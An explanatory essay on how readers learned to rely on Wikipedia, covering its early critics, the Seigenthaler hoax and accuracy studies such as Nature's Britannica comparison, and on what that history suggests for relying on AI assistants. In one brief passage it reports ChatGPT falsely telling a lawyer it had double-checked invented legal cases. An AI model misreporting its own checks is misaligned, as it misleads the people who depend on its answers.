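# What the history of trust in Wikipedia teaches about relying on AI assistants

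## What is Wikipedia, and what does it mean to rely on a source well?

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers write and edit. Jimmy Wales and Larry Sanger launched it on January 15, 2001. The Wikimedia Foundation, an American nonprofit funded mainly by readers' donations, has hosted it since 2003. The English edition has more than 7 million articles. Together, the over 300 language editions have more than 68 million articles, and editors make about 15 million changes a month.

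Wikipedia began as a side project of Nupedia, an encyclopedia that Wales and Sanger were already running. Experts wrote Nupedia's articles, which then went through a formal review. Sanger proposed a second site with looser rules to supply material for the first. Nupedia shut down in 2003, and Wikipedia absorbed its text.

### How a wiki works

A wiki is a website whose readers can edit its pages in the browser. Suppose a reader of a Wikipedia article about a small town changes the founding year from 1842 to 1824. On most articles nobody has to approve the change, so the next visitor sees 1824. The software keeps the old version and records the time of the edit and the editor's user name, which need not be a real name, on the article's history page. Anyone can open that page, compare the two versions and restore the old one. This is called a revert, and the history page lists it like any other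 edit. Editors who disagree can discuss the change on the article's public talk page.

Another editor or a bot might catch the mistake. Registered editors keep watchlists, which notify them of changes to articles they care about. Volunteers patrol newly created pages, and bots (community-approved programs) automatically reject some bad edits. But no one systematically reviews every change, so readers will see the wrong year until somebody notices it.

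The openness also has limits. On the English edition, only someone with an account at least four days old and at least ten edits can create a new article. Administrators, experienced volunteers with extra powers, can restrict editing on pages that attract long disputes or vandalism. On some of those pages, an established user must approve a newcomer's edit before it appears. Wikipedia also requires verifiability, which means that readers must be able to check a claim against a reliable published source. Editors may tag or delete a statement that has no citation, even if it is true. So the town's founding year should have a footnote, and if two editors disagree over whether it was 1842 or 1824, the cited source should count for more than either editor's word.

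A traditional encyclopedia checks its entries before publication, while Wikipedia does most of its checking afterwards. *Toward an Epistemology of Wikipedia* (Fallis, 2008) points out that readers of both rarely know who wrote an entry, and trust it because they trust the process that produced it.

### How an AI assistant answers

An AI assistant is a conversational system that runs on a large language model. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text, including Wikipedia, to predict what comes next, then tune it to give the kind of answers people prefer. The model writes an answer piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. Without web search, it has only the patterns it learned in training and no stored article to look up. With web search, the surrounding software runs a query and adds text from the pages it finds to the model's input, and the answer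 usually includes links. Either way, the answer can be wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) stresses that wrong answers are often fluent and convincing, and that the explanation attached to an answer need not reflect how the model arrived at it. Researchers call a false statement or invented source that an assistant presents as fact a hallucination. Answers also vary, partly because the software usually picks among likely continuations with some randomness. Kim and colleagues cite many studies in which models changed their answer when users challenged it, reworded the question or asked again. Earlier conversation, saved details about the user, a new version of the model or different search results can also change the answer. Two people who ask for the town's founding year may therefore get different years, and neither sees the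 other's answer.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Nobody has time to check everything. Bruckman (2021), a scholar of online communities, gives the example of climate science and immunology, where the best a person without a graduate degree in the field can do is rely on sources they trust. They must still decide which sources to rely on, and how far. In everyday speech, people treat three separate ideas here as one.

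*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on how people work with machines, defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Trustworthiness is a property of the source and doesn't depend on how anyone feels about it. Reliance is an action, which for a reader means acting on a source's answer without checking it independently.

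Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the others. Lee and See observe that an operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) raise the case of a worker who distrusts a system but has to use it anyway. Heavy use also doesn't make a source trustworthy, so Wikipedia's visitor numbers alone are not evidence of how accurate it is. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real conversations with language models, repeats a warning from earlier reviews against treating people's dependence on a system as evidence that the system deserves it.

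Most philosophers take trust to be reliance plus some further ingredient, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*. Annette Baier tied that ingredient to betrayal, since a broken alarm clock can disappoint its owner but cannot betray them. By that test, it is doubtful that anyone trusts an encyclopedia or a chatbot, as opposed to the people behind it. But a thinner sense of trust, expecting the source to be right, seems to be enough for deciding whether to act on an answer. Even in this thinner sense, trust usually has the three parts philosophers describe (A trusts B to do X). A reader can sensibly trust Wikipedia for the boiling point of ethanol and be much warier of its account of a politician's latest scandal.

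Suppose an AI assistant answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Two users, Ana and Ben, each accept 80 of the answers and check the other 20. If asked how often they trust the assistant, both might say "about four times in five".

| | User accepts the answer | User rejects or checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right (90)** | Sound reliance: Ana 78, Ben 72 | Under-reliance: Ana 12, Ben 18 |
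| **Answer is wrong (10)** | Over-reliance: Ana 2, Ben 8 | Sound caution: Ana 8, Ben 2 |

Over-reliance means accepting wrong answers, and under-reliance means rejecting or needlessly checking right ones. Raees and Papangelis define both terms almost the same way, but count only rejection as under-reliance. For someone looking up facts, needless checking also matters because it uses up the time the assistant was supposed to save.

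Ana and Ben each check 20 answers, but they choose them differently. Eighty of the questions concern well-documented matters, and the assistant gets 78 of those right. The other 20 are obscure, and it gets only 12 right. Ana checks the obscure ones, so she catches 8 of the 10 errors and lets 2 through. Ben checks every fifth answer whatever it is about, so on average he catches 2 and lets 8 through. Ana's reliance is calibrated, meaning that it rises and falls with how often the source is right on that kind of question. Lee and See would say that Ben's trust lacks functional specificity, because it does not separate what the machine does well from what it does badly. Ben is close to the extreme case that *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) works out mathematically, a "blind" user who cannot see how reliable the model is on the task at hand and so has to adopt or refuse it based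 on its average performance.

A user who accepted all 100 answers would be right 90 times without any effort. Raees and Papangelis do not call this appropriate reliance, because the user is only complying and would have accepted a worse system's answers just as readily. In their review of 22 experiments, they also point out that tables like the one above leave out what the user believed beforehand. Someone who already knew the capital of Australia and accepts "Canberra" is counted in the top left cell without having needed the assistant. Ten of the 22 experiments avoided this problem by recording the person's own answer before showing the advice, then scoring only the cases where the two differed.

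Relying too much on a source and relying too little both do damage. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes despite having the expertise to do otherwise. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes people who hesitate to accept a model's predictions even when the model is substantially more accurate than humans. It argues that under-reliance can be as harmful as over-reliance, though fewer researchers study it.

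### When to check

Ana's 12 checks on right answers count as under-reliance in the table, but that is a verdict from hindsight. She knew that obscure questions were risky and could not know which 8 of the 20 answers were wrong. What she needs is a rule she can apply beforehand, and a simple one exists. Check when the chance of error times the cost of an error is greater than the cost of checking:

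*p* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of the check. In 1986, W. Edwards Deming, a leading writer on quality control, proposed a similar rule for factories, which should inspect every incoming part once the share of defective parts passes a threshold. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) gives that threshold as the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a defective one. This is the same inequality, rearranged as *p* > *c*/*L*.

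Suppose someone plans a day trip around a museum's opening days, relying on a source that is wrong on 1 in 25 questions of that kind. A wrong answer would waste five hours, or 300 minutes, while checking the museum's own website takes 5 minutes. The expected loss from not checking is 300 ÷ 25 = 12 minutes, so checking is worthwhile.

If the same person asks the same question out of idle curiosity, with no trip planned, they might lose 20 minutes to a wrong answer, which is probably a generous estimate. The expected loss falls to 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8 minutes, so a 5-minute check isn't worthwhile, even though the source is no more accurate than before. With this error rate and this check, checking becomes worthwhile once the loss from a wrong answer exceeds 125 minutes.

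Whether Wikipedia is reliable enough therefore depends on what the reader is using it for. Fallis argued in 2008 that an error matters little to a reader who is just curious but a great deal to one choosing a medical treatment or a large investment, and that the second reader should probably consult an independent source whatever encyclopedia they started from.

The rule also explains Ana's habits. Her assistant is wrong on 8 of 20 obscure questions, so a 5-minute check is worthwhile there if a mistake would waste more than 12.5 minutes. On the well-documented questions, where it makes 2 errors in 80, the check is worthwhile only if a mistake would waste more than 200 minutes. Quicker checks lower these thresholds. If the museum check took 1 minute instead of 5, it would be worthwhile once a mistake would waste more than 25 minutes. *Information Literacy for Mortals*, an essay from Project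 Information Literacy, a research institute that studies how students look for information, describes teaching students to make a few simple moves before any deep analysis. Its case for quick checks can be read as an application of the same rule.

Besides accepting or checking an answer, a reader can discard it. *PA-User* (2026), a computer simulation of people reading AI-generated content, lets each simulated user accept, verify or discard that content. The choice depends on the user's trust, how much effort the user has available and the stakes. The simulation takes its values for the stakes from published surveys about trust in AI: 0.95 for medicine, 0.85 for finance and 0.20 for casual explanations, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the stakes are set to zero everywhere, the simulated user accepts everything. What simulated users do is no evidence of what real people do, but discarding is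 still an option to consider. It may be sensible when an error would have serious consequences and the reader has no practical way to check the answer.

This arithmetic assumes that checking always catches the error. Baudin explicitly assumes a test for factory parts that is always right, but looking something up is seldom that reliable. If a check catches only a fraction *d* of errors, the left side of the rule shrinks to *d* × *p* × *L*. In the museum case, where a check takes 5 minutes, one that catches half the errors saves 6 minutes on average and is barely worth making, while one that catches a third saves only 4 and is not. A check can fail because the second source copied the first, and Fallis noted that many websites reproduce Wikipedia's text.

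The inputs are uncertain too. Few people know a source's error rate on a particular kind of question to within a factor of two, and Baudin concedes that even manufacturers struggle to estimate the cost of letting a defect through. But rough figures are often good enough. The museum check, if it works, is worth doing if the source's error rate is above 1 in 60, so the traveller only needs to know that the rate is higher than that.

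To rely on a source well, a reader therefore needs some idea of where it goes wrong and a practical way to check for those errors. Several writers have compared ChatGPT, the assistant OpenAI released in November 2022, with Wikipedia in its early years, including Geiger (2023) in *ChatGPT is this generation's Wikipedia* and researchers from Project Information Literacy in Inside Higher Ed. Over two decades, Wikipedia's readers learned roughly when to rely on it. Whether users of AI assistants can do the same depends on whether the assistants resemble Wikipedia only in the alarm they first caused or also in giving people the means to check them.

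## Why was Wikipedia distrusted at first, and were the reasons good?

By November 2004, nearly 30,000 people had written roughly 1.1 million Wikipedia articles in 109 languages. Hardly anyone had measured how accurate those articles were, so critics mostly based their arguments on how volunteers produced them. The debate also involved some rivalry. The New Atlantis reported Wales's prediction that the Encyclopædia Britannica would be "crushed out of existence within five years", and the best-known attack on Wikipedia came from Robert McHenry, a former editor in chief of Britannica.

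### Does an open article improve?

McHenry (2004), in *The Faith-Based Encyclopedia*, reduced Wikipedia's method to three steps. First, anyone can publish an article, whatever they know about the subject. Second, anyone can change it. Third, an "unspecified quasi-Darwinian process" preserves the work of the best-informed contributors, so the article settles at the highest accuracy. McHenry accepted the first two steps as a description of how Wikipedia worked, but called the third a matter of faith.

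McHenry tested Wikipedia on its article about Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary. Hamilton's birth year is uncertain, either 1755 or 1757, and McHenry thought a reference work should at least mention the doubt. The article gave 1755 without comment, yet some of the ages in the text fitted only 1757. It also gave two different years for Hamilton's departure from the Treasury. On the history page, McHenry found that earlier versions had used 1757 and had given a consistent departure date. Later editors had changed some figures and missed others. The article had been "edited into mediocrity", as McHenry put it, and was worse after more than 150 edits than it had been before.

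One article, which McHenry picked because he knew of a trap in it, can't show what usually happens, but it does refute the idea that articles only get better. Suppose, for illustration, that careless editors add two errors a month to an article and careful ones fix a quarter of the existing errors each month. The total then moves toward eight, where additions and fixes balance, so an article that starts with 20 errors improves and one that starts with three gets worse. The balance point depends on the two rates, which nobody can work out just from knowing that anyone may edit.

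Fallis, who defends Wikipedia, agrees that its success needs explaining. One popular explanation is the wisdom of crowds. In 1906, about 800 visitors to an English livestock show guessed the weight of an ox, and the average guess was within a pound of the truth. Fallis doubts that Wikipedia works this way, because only a few people work on any given article, and the text is whatever the last editor left, not an average of their views. He thinks a better explanation lies partly in Wikipedia's rules, including verifiability. Faulty software eventually fails when somebody runs it, but a wrong date can stay in an encyclopedia indefinitely. Requiring sources at least means the date can be checked against published work.

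### Should experts have the last word?

Sanger had left the project by the time he published his own criticism, *Why Wikipedia Must Jettison Its Anti-Elitism*, in December 2004. He argued that librarians, teachers and academics would not trust Wikipedia without some form of expert review, however accurate it was. He did not argue that it was unreliable. He also thought Wikipedia was driving experts away, because specialists who edited disputed articles had to defend their changes against people who knew less, and got little sympathy if they complained. As a result, he thought, specialized articles would be good only where Wikipedia happened to attract good authors. He wanted an official policy of deference to experts, and a board of academics to manage a selection of approved articles.

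The best reply is that expert control also has drawbacks. Fallis points out that it might deter other contributors and slow new articles and updates. Nupedia, which used expert review, had finished only about two dozen articles. Sanger then tried his remedy in a rival encyclopedia, Citizendium, which promised "gentle expert oversight" and required real names, according to Edge (2007). It never grew beyond a small fraction of Wikipedia's size. That is weak evidence about the quality of expert-led articles, because any latecomer would have struggled against an established site, but it does suggest that getting enough people to write them is hard.

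Sanger later conceded that Wikipedia's articles are as good as they are largely because editors voluntarily defer to knowledgeable people. He wrote this in the abstract of his 2009 paper, reprinted in P2P Foundation's *The Epistemology of Wikipedia*. He still held that aggressive editors drive some of those people off. The Signpost (2009), Wikipedia's community newspaper, quotes his view that quality depends on what "the most persistent and aggressive people who follow an article" permit.

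### The Seigenthaler biography

Other critics worried about accountability. Peter Denning and three other computer scientists, quoted by Fallis, complained in 2005 that "no one stands officially behind" Wikipedia's information. A newspaper has a reason to check its facts because it may lose readers or a libel suit if it prints a falsehood, while a Wikipedia editor can work under an invented name and risk nothing.

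On May 26, 2005, an unregistered user created an article about John Seigenthaler, a retired Nashville newspaper editor who had been an aide to Robert Kennedy in the early 1960s. According to the article, people had for a time suspected Seigenthaler of involvement in the assassinations of both John and Robert Kennedy, and he had lived in the Soviet Union from 1971 to 1984. Both claims were false. Three days later another editor corrected the spelling of "early" and changed nothing else.

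The article stood for about four months, until Seigenthaler's friend Victor Johnson found it in September. Wales removed the false versions from the public history in October, but they stayed up for weeks on sites that copied Wikipedia's text. Seigenthaler then told the story in USA Today, calling it "Internet character assassination". American law treats a site like Wikipedia as a host rather than a publisher, so his legal claim was against the author, whom he could not identify. Daniel Brandt, a critic of Wikipedia, traced the author's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) to a Nashville delivery company. A manager there confessed in December to writing the article as a joke on a colleague.

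McHenry had worried that ignorant people would spoil articles that others were trying to improve, but in this case hardly anyone was looking at the article. Fallis argues that errors in little-read articles matter less because they mislead fewer people. That seems right for readers, but a malicious paragraph can hurt the person it describes even if few people see it.

In December 2005 Wales stopped unregistered users from creating articles on the English edition, though they could still edit existing ones. This was a modest obstacle, since anyone could register in a minute. It might have made the hoaxer harder to trace, because an account hides the user's IP address from the public. The policy on biographies of living people, which editors wrote the same month, dealt with the harm more directly. Anyone who wants to include a contentious claim about a living person must supply a good source,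 and editors should remove such claims if they are unsourced or poorly sourced, without waiting for a discussion. Since 2010, a new biography of a living person that cites no source has also faced deletion within days.

### Essjay's credentials

A Wikipedia administrator with the user name Essjay claimed on his profile to be a tenured professor of religion with a doctorate in theology and a degree in canon law. The New Yorker repeated these details in a July 2006 article about Wikipedia. Early in 2007 Wikia, a company Wales had co-founded, hired Essjay, who then gave his real name, Ryan Jordan. He was 24, had no advanced degree and had never taught. The New Yorker published a correction.

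Wales at first treated Jordan's professor persona as a harmless pseudonym. He asked Jordan to give up his positions after learning that Jordan had used the false credentials in arguments with other editors. In one argument, Jordan had defended *Catholicism for Dummies* as a source by saying that he often assigned it to his students. Jordan left Wikipedia in March 2007.

Jordan had earned his standing mostly through thousands of edits and patient work on disputes, and any editor could have looked up the book he cited. Even so, an unchecked claim to a doctorate could help win an argument, although Wikipedia's rules gave it no weight. Sanger's proposed policy of deference would have rewarded Jordan unless somebody verified his identity. Sanger could answer that this is why Citizendium required real names.

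Wales proposed that editors who claim credentials should have to prove them. In 2008, Fallis described this rule as already in force, but editors never adopted it as binding policy. Many preferred to ignore credentials and insist on sources.

### Better than the alternatives?

McHenry compared a Wikipedia reader to a visitor to a public restroom, who cannot know who used it before. The Economist asked in reply whether he would prefer to have no public lavatories at all. Fallis likewise judges a source by whether people are better informed with it than without it. Without Wikipedia, he says, most people would use whatever free pages a search engine returned, and few would open Britannica. Studies had found a good deal of false information on such pages, while the journal *Nature* had found Wikipedia's science articles only slightly less accurate than Britannica's. So people are probably better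 off with Wikipedia. Fallis adds that it also lets many people learn a lot quickly.

The argument is convincing for someone whose alternative is a random website. It is much weaker for a doctor with a professional database or a student with a university library. Even where it holds, it shows only that Wikipedia is worth having, which doesn't help a reader decide whether to believe a particular sentence.

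### How would a reader know?

Magnus (2009) examines that decision in *On Trusting Wikipedia*. He dismisses the missing author as a "red herring", because people believe a New York Times story by trusting the newspaper, without knowing anything about the reporter. He argues that a claim in Wikipedia is more like a claim somebody made in New York than a claim in the New York Times, because Wikipedia's articles vary too much for readers to trust its name in the same way.

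Magnus lists five ways people judge what they read online and argues that Wikipedia interferes with all of them to some degree. Sixteen years later, Magnus applied the same tests to AI in *On trusting chatbots*.

| Test | Problem with Wikipedia | Problem with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| **Authority:** is the source reliable? | Quality varies too much from article to article | It produces true and false sentences in the same way |
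| **Style:** does the writer sound like an expert? | Editors polish the prose without checking the facts | It imitates expert prose whether or not the content is right |
| **Content:** is the claim plausible? | Earlier readers have already removed the obvious nonsense | An absurd answer is a warning, but a plausible one may be a guess |
| **Calibration:** is it right about what the reader already knows? | Other readers know the same things and have fixed those parts | Success on one topic is a poor guide to the next |
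| **Sampling:** do other sources agree? | Many of them copied Wikipedia | Asking again, or asking another chatbot, adds little |

An editor fixed one spelling mistake in the Seigenthaler article, which illustrates the problem with judging an article's accuracy by its style. Fallis replies that such clues were never very useful, since research on websites found no link between spelling or grammar mistakes and inaccuracy.

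Magnus illustrates the plausibility check with a calculation in which editors accept every true claim and reject 95% of false ones. If they start with 100 claims, 90 of them false, they delete all but four or five of the false ones. Roughly a third of what remains is then false, and all of it looks plausible. A reader with the same sense of plausibility would have believed the same 14 or 15 claims after seeing the original 100. The editing therefore adds no false beliefs, but it removes about 85 absurd claims that would have warned the reader to distrust the rest. Fallis notes that readers with a poorer sense of plausibility benefit, because they never see the absurd claims. The example also assumes a very high share of false claims at the start. If only 10 of the 100 were false, fewer than 1 in 100 of the remaining claims would be false.

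Magnus suggests that readers follow Wikipedia's links to other sources and learn to read its history and discussion pages, rather than avoid the site. He warns that an urban myth can survive many rounds of sincere editing, and he admits that his advice is thin.

His chatbot examples are dated. In 2023 he asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a term found in only a handful of philosophy papers. It could give a good answer on the broader topic of inductive risk and then attribute the thesis to James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, even though the question contained the right names. An assistant with web search might now look the term up. But greater accuracy does not make style a useful clue again, because the remaining mistakes are written as fluently as the correct answers.

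### Which objections apply to AI assistants?

McHenry's missing step, Sanger's complaint about experts and the worry about anonymity all concern how Wikipedia is produced. They are reasons to expect mistakes, but they can't tell us how many there will be. The Hamilton errors and the Seigenthaler biography are actual failures, but they come from only two articles. A reader deciding whether to check Wikipedia needs to know the chance of error, which has to be measured.

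AI assistants' answers also lack a named author, and that alone is as weak an objection to them as it was to Wikipedia. But a person wrote each sentence in Wikipedia and usually meant it, whereas nobody asserts a chatbot's sentences. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, thinks this rules out trusting an AI as one trusts a person, because a trustworthy informant has to present what they believe, and he argues that generative AI believes nothing. But he borrows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well without believing it. Pritchard says the teacher's pupils can and should rely on what she teaches, so his argument does not by itself count against relying on an AI.

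He also argues that a trustworthy source must be one that could not easily have gone wrong, and that being right most of the time is not enough. His example is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but nearly fails on every jump, which we should not trust. The example is persuasive largely because a failed parachute can kill someone, whereas a 1% risk of error about a film's release date is easy to live with. The standard also seems too strict for Wikipedia, where a reader may arrive just before or just after somebody removes a false statement.

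The objection about credentials applies almost unchanged to AI assistants. An assistant has no credentials, and it can sound like a professor of theology as easily as Jordan did. Wikipedia responded by judging claims by their sources, which helps with an assistant only if the page it links to supports the claim.

Accountability works differently for AI assistants because a known company runs each one and can be blamed or sued, even though no person vouches for the individual sentence. In practice, the user can be penalized. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers for citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had invented. According to Magnus, one of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked, though it had no access to the relevant legal databases.

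McHenry's objection applies least well to assistants, since strangers cannot rewrite an assistant's answers the way they rewrote Hamilton's biography. But the company can change the model. Magnus observes that when a chatbot stops giving a notorious wrong answer, it may have improved in general, or engineers may have patched that one answer. Users have little way to tell which, whereas McHenry could compare old versions of the Hamilton article and see exactly what had gotten worse.

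## How accurate did Wikipedia turn out to be?

In December 2005, about two weeks after Seigenthaler told his story in USA Today, the journal Nature published a count of the mistakes in Wikipedia's science articles. Its news staff had picked 50 scientific topics, taken the entry on each from the websites of Wikipedia and the Encyclopædia Britannica, and sent each pair to an expert without saying which entry came from which encyclopedia. The experts looked for factual errors, critical omissions and misleading statements, and 42 returned usable reviews. The staff then counted the faults they reported.

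### Close to Britannica, or a third worse?

The reviewers found eight serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts, four in each encyclopedia. The totals below include these errors. Nature's article reads as if they were additional, but its later reply to Britannica gives eight serious errors "out of a total of 285". The Signpost's *Nature study measures Wikipedia against Britannica* added a tally by a member of Nature's staff of which encyclopedia did better on each topic.

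| | Wikipedia | Britannica |
|---|---|---|
| Faults in 42 entries | 162 | 123 |
| Faults per entry | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Serious errors | 4 | 4 |
| Topics on which it had fewer faults (10 were tied) | 10 | 22 |
| Entries with no faults | 4 | 2 |

Nature concluded that Wikipedia "comes close" to Britannica. Britannica replied that Wikipedia had a third more inaccuracies. Both descriptions fit the numbers. Wikipedia's 162 faults are 32% more than Britannica's 123, but the difference of 39 is less than one per entry. If each entry made 100 statements and every fault were a false statement, 96.1% of Wikipedia's statements would be true, compared with 97.1% of Britannica's.

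At those rates, a 5-minute check is worthwhile if a mistake would waste more than about 130 minutes with Wikipedia, or 170 with Britannica. Readers whose potential loss is clearly above or below both figures would treat the two encyclopedias the same way. The ratio between the rates matters more to a publisher who wants to know which encyclopedia is more accurate.

Britannica's lead was also less certain than it looks from the totals. Wikipedia's entry on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev had 19 errors and Britannica's had 8. Without that topic, Wikipedia had about a quarter more errors than Britannica. If the two encyclopedias were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 22 to 10 would still come up by chance about one time in 20. Britannica was probably better, but 42 topics are too few to show by how much.

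### What survives of Britannica's objections?

Encyclopædia Britannica demanded a retraction from Nature in March 2006. Its *Fatally Flawed* (2006) objected to the texts that Nature had sent to reviewers. The reviewer of the lipids entry saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article, and listed as missing some topics covered in the rest of the article. For the aldol reaction, a standard reaction in organic chemistry, Nature's staff had joined passages from two Britannica articles with a phrase they wrote themselves. At least four other texts came from Britannica's yearbooks or its encyclopedia for students.

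The company also complained that Nature had accepted its reviewers' claims without checking them. One reviewer had marked Crotone, the modern name of an Italian town, as a misspelling of Crotona. Others had reported omissions that Britannica considered editorial choices, such as leaving the chemical equation out of its description of the Haber process for making ammonia.

Nature (2006) refused to retract its comparison. It admitted that it had not checked the reviewers' claims, but argued that because the reviewers didn't know which encyclopedia they were reading, their mistakes were as likely to count against Wikipedia as against Britannica. It had used excerpts from both encyclopedias to keep the lengths comparable. It had included Britannica's yearbooks because it was comparing websites, and a search of Britannica's site returned them.

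In a longer reply, Nature conceded that the combined aldol text might have confused its reviewer, but said two of the four faults there were plain errors of fact. It added that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the 123 faults and had since corrected many of them. Some of Britannica's objections were also weak. It had called Mendeleev the 17th child in his family, and when the reviewer said he was the 13th, Britannica replied that scholars disagree over whether he was the 13th or the 14th.

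Blind reviewing is a good answer to the complaint about careless reviewers. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about excerpts, because Nature's staff chose them and knew which encyclopedia each came from. An honest reviewer who sees 350 words out of 6,000 will still find gaps. Lipids was one of the four topics on which reviewers found no faults in Wikipedia's entries, and Britannica disputed criticisms of its own entries on all four.

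If Britannica was right about every fault it disputed, its entries would still have at least 62 faults, or about 1.5 per entry, compared with Wikipedia's 3.9. But that comparison assumes that all 162 faults reported in Wikipedia were real, and Britannica had no reason to check them. If the reviewers were wrong equally often about both, both totals would be lower, but Wikipedia would still have a third more faults. Outsiders could not recount the faults because Nature withheld the full reviews, partly to protect the reviewers' anonymity.

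So the absolute error counts are unreliable, and the true gap may well have been wider than a third. The counts still support the rougher conclusion that experts found something to correct in most entries of both encyclopedias, and that serious errors were rare in both.

### Did the evidence or the publicity change minds?

Nature's name probably made the comparison seem more rigorous than it was. The Signpost (2006) pointed out that it was an informal survey by journalists, published in the news section without the peer review that Nature's scientific papers undergo. Many reports then overstated the result. The Associated Press ran the headline "Wikipedia Science Topics As Accurate As Britannica", and Times Higher Education (2005) ran a similar one, *Wikipedia matches Encyclopaedia Britannica for science, peer review finds*.

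Academics sometimes overstated the Nature study's findings too. *Qualität der Wikipedia* (Hammwöhner, Fuchs and colleagues, 2007) carefully lists the study's limits, but still says that it put Wikipedia's quality on a level with Britannica's. The first headlines appeared within hours, while Nature posted the details of its method more than a week later and Britannica's rebuttal took three months.

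There seems to be no survey of what teachers or librarians thought before and after *Nature*'s study, so nobody can say for certain what changed their minds. But a German computer magazine, *c't*, had published a result more favourable to Wikipedia 14 months earlier, and it never became nearly as famous in the English-speaking world. This suggests that much of the *Nature* study's influence came from its timing and the journal's reputation.

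The comparison did deserve attention for counting the mistakes in Britannica, because critics had often measured Wikipedia against an ideal encyclopedia rather than a real one. Michael Twidale, an information scientist, told Nature that the established standard was "18-carat", not 24-carat.

### Tests in other subjects

For its 2004 test, *c't* chose an easy, a moderate and a difficult topic in each of 22 subjects. According to *Experts report*, a blog post about the test, specialists rated the articles in three digital encyclopedias from 1 to 5. The historian Roy Rosenzweig reports in *Can History Be Open Source?* (2006) that the German Wikipedia scored 3.6, ahead of Brockhaus, a long-established German encyclopedia, at 3.3 and Microsoft's Encarta at 3.1. The ratings combined correctness with completeness and clarity, so Wikipedia could have won by covering more rather than by making fewer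 mistakes.

In 2007 *c't* examined 56 topics closely and found no more errors in Wikipedia than in three commercial rivals. Later that year the magazine *Stern* had a research institute grade 50 articles from Wikipedia and 50 from Brockhaus. On a scale from 1 (best) to 6, Wikipedia scored 1.6 for accuracy and Brockhaus 2.3, though the institute found Brockhaus more clearly written.

For his own test, Rosenzweig closely read 25 Wikipedia biographies of figures from American history and found clear factual errors in 4. Encarta did worse, with errors in at least 3 of 10 biographies. American National Biography Online, a specialized work written largely by professional historians, did better, with at least one error in 25 biographies. Most of Wikipedia's mistakes were small, and some were popular myths, such as the story that the financier Haym Salomon lent the American government hundreds of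 thousands of dollars during the Revolution and was never repaid. Encarta and Britannica included the same story, so comparing all three would have made a reader more confident in a false claim.

In 2008 Lucy Holman Rector compared nine Wikipedia articles on historical topics with other reference works and put Wikipedia's accuracy at 80%, against 95 or 96% for the others. This is hard to reconcile with Rosenzweig's findings, because if a fifth of all statements were wrong, hardly any biography would be free of errors. Nine articles is a small sample, and the two researchers probably also counted different things as mistakes.

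Tests of drug information found few false statements but many gaps. In 2008 Kevin Clauson and colleagues looked for answers to a set of questions in Wikipedia and in Medscape Drug Reference, a professionally edited database. *Wikipedia: A Key Tool for Global Public Health Promotion* reports that they found answers to 82.5% of the questions in Medscape and 40% in Wikipedia. Wikipedia's articles often left out doses, drug interactions, and contraindications (reasons a patient should not take a drug). Some of these omissions were deliberate. Wikipedia's style guide discourages editors from listing doses, partly because someone could tamper with a figure and cause serious harm.

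*Accuracy and Completeness of Drug Information in Wikipedia* (Kräenbring et al., 2014) checked articles on 100 drugs against facts that standard pharmacology textbooks had in common. Wikipedia was 99.7% accurate and 83.8% complete. Facts that textbooks agree on are well established, so one would expect Wikipedia to do best on them. Incompleteness matters for patients because a missing warning can do as much harm as a false statement. For example, a reader might conclude that a drug is safe with alcohol because the article doesn't mention alcohol.

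An article can also get every fact right and still favour one side. Shane Greenstein and Feng Zhu of Harvard Business School measured political slant by counting phrases that one American party used in Congress much more than the other. They compared nearly 4,000 pairs of articles on American politics and found that Wikipedia was more slanted overall than Britannica and leaned further toward the Democrats. Much of the difference arose because Wikipedia's articles were longer and so contained more of these phrases. Word for word, the two encyclopedias hardly differed in bias. The gap was also smaller for articles that editors had revised more often. Counting phrases is a crude method, because an article may use a party's slogan only to explain it.

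### Why do the results differ so much?

Studies disagree partly because researchers count different things. A 2014 paper in an American medical journal concluded that most Wikipedia articles on the ten costliest medical conditions contained errors. That can be consistent with 99.7% accuracy, because if an article makes 250 statements and each has a 99.7% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is wrong is 53%. Long articles therefore look worse when researchers count errors per article or count the articles with any error.

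Nature tried to avoid this problem by matching the lengths of the entries. Wikipedia editors at first thought their entries were still longer than Britannica's, which would have meant fewer errors per word. But The Signpost reported that the editors had apparently overlooked some of Britannica's material.

Wikipedia's results also depended on what it was compared with. It compared well with general encyclopedias such as Encarta and less well with specialized works such as Medscape. The German comparisons it won were against Brockhaus, whose articles were very short. Hammwöhner and colleagues compared 100 topics and found that 90 of the Brockhaus articles had fewer than 200 words, while 54 of Wikipedia's had more. Three student members of the team judged which article in each pair was more complete, but they knew which encyclopedia each came from and did not check whether the articles were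 correct. All three chose Wikipedia 59 times and Brockhaus 17 times.

Wikipedia's accuracy varies by subject and language because different people write the articles. Hammwöhner and colleagues expect scientific topics to attract different authors from topics of general knowledge, so they think Nature's result applies to science at most. Each language edition also has its own editors and text. Kräenbring and colleagues got similar results in German and English, but only for drugs that appear in every textbook. A good score for the German Wikipedia is weak evidence that an English article on a local politician is accurate.

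### Facts that contradict each other

Tests that depend on experts tend to be small, but Rosenzweig noticed a kind of error that readers can find without expertise, a contradiction between two articles. Wikipedia's article on the landscape designer Andrew Jackson Downing dated the design of Central Park to 1853, while its article on Calvert Vaux, one of the park's designers, correctly dated his win in the design competition to 1858.

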